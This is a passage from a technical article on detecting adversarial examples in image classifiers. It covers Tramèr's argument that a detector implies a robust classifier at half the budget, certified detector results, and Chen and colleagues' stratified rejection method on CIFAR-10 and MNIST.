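The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. Each pixel value can take 9 values within 4/255 of its starting point, so an exhaustive search around one CIFAR-10 image would cover up to $9^{3072}$ candidates. One could search for an accepted image with gradient descent instead, and if the detector were as robust as its designers believed, any accepted image found within $\epsilon/2$ would have the right label. But adaptive attackers run a similar search, and they keep finding accepted images with wrong labels.

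Good results against non-adaptive attacks don't conflict with the theorem, because robust risk takes the worst case over every input within the budget, while a test with FGSM or C&W samples a few of them. The check applies when someone treats such a test as evidence about all attacks. Most of the 14 papers reported only tests of this kind.

The theorem also does not apply to attackers with limited knowledge or a limited number of queries. An input that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels counts toward the robust risk even if nobody could find it in practice. A detector with secret parameters could therefore have a high robust risk and still stop real attackers. This has to be tested empirically, and the attacks that transferred between separately trained density estimates and autoencoders are discouraging.

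The distance also has to be a metric. Tramèr points out that patch size, the usual distance for adversarial patches (sticker-like areas that the attacker may fill with anything), breaks the triangle inequality. The constraints on word-swapping attacks combine a similarity score with a grammar check, and probably don't form a metric either.

The most debatable step is the inference that a detector's claimed robustness is probably wrong because it would imply a very robust slow classifier. Such a classifier might be easier to build than a fast one, but Tramèr doubts it because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones, and earlier work had proved that, in a synthetic task with Gaussian classes, more robustness requires more data regardless of computation. The construction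 needs no more training data than the detector did, and its extra computation happens only after training.

Later theory partly supports this. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting adversarial inputs with answering them correctly when attackers and defenders have bounded resources. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification. They also built a generative task, where one input can have many valid answers, and proved under standard and less standard cryptographic assumptions that a defender can answer adversarial inputs correctly but can't detect them.

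*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a revised version of that paper, reports a result in the opposite direction. On another constructed generative task, a defence that computes more after seeing the input can resist attackers that defeat every fixed model published in advance, even when the defenders have the same training budget. Extra computation at test time can therefore improve robustness in principle. However, the tasks are artificial, and neither result is a reason to expect the same for classifying photographs.

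### Certified detectors and the price of rejection

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds, so a weak attack can't inflate their figures. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 detector with a certified classifier at half the budget:

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

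This roughly matches what the theorem and its converse predict, and the certified detector is fast enough to use. Tramèr concedes that the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computation does help with certification. With it, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the ball.

By the estimate above, the factor of two could in principle let a detector at 8/255 match a classifier's 86% at 4/255, compared with 74% for the same classifier without rejection. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to achieve that gain. Its method takes an adversarially trained classifier, runs ten PGD steps around each input within a radius of about 1.4/255, and rejects the input if the prediction changes. This is a version of the converse that needs less computation, and its radius is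 small enough that it rejects only about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method had 57% robust accuracy with detection under the paper's strongest attacks, against 50% for the same training method with a simple confidence threshold. Evaluating with AutoAttack alone would have given 61.5%. At 16/255 the accuracy fell to 22%. Rejection therefore helps somewhat, but the method is well below the 74% that the leading classifier reaches at 8/255 without rejecting anything. Part of that difference presumably comes from the smaller training effort behind the method's base network.

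Chen and colleagues also object that Tramèr and others don't count rejecting an altered input as an error. On MNIST, one earlier method had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at an L∞ budget of 0.4 and rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of test digits, some change of at most 0.02 triggered a rejection. An attacker could shut such a system down with changes that wouldn't have fooled the classifier, and a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign still needs someone to take over.

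They therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than $\alpha\epsilon$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ this is Tramèr's definition, and at $\alpha=1$ rejection is never allowed. For two classes, they prove that rejecting everything within $\delta\epsilon$ of a classifier's decision boundary gives an error no higher than the classifier's robust error at

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\},$$

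and that on some data no method does better. The best choice is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\epsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\epsilon$. With $\alpha=0$ this is the factor of two again. If the system must answer correctly for changes up to a quarter of the budget, the classifier has to be robust at five-eighths of the budget instead of half, and the advantage of rejection disappears as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

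Rejection can help more when the attacker isn't limited to a set distance from the original input. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Balcan and colleagues for attackers who can move an input's features only within a random subspace. Any classifier that must always answer is provably vulnerable to these attackers, while a nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects inputs too far from its training points can withstand them. That rule is similar to density detection, but the guarantee depends on the subspace being random, and an attacker who can follow the gradient chooses which direction to move the features.
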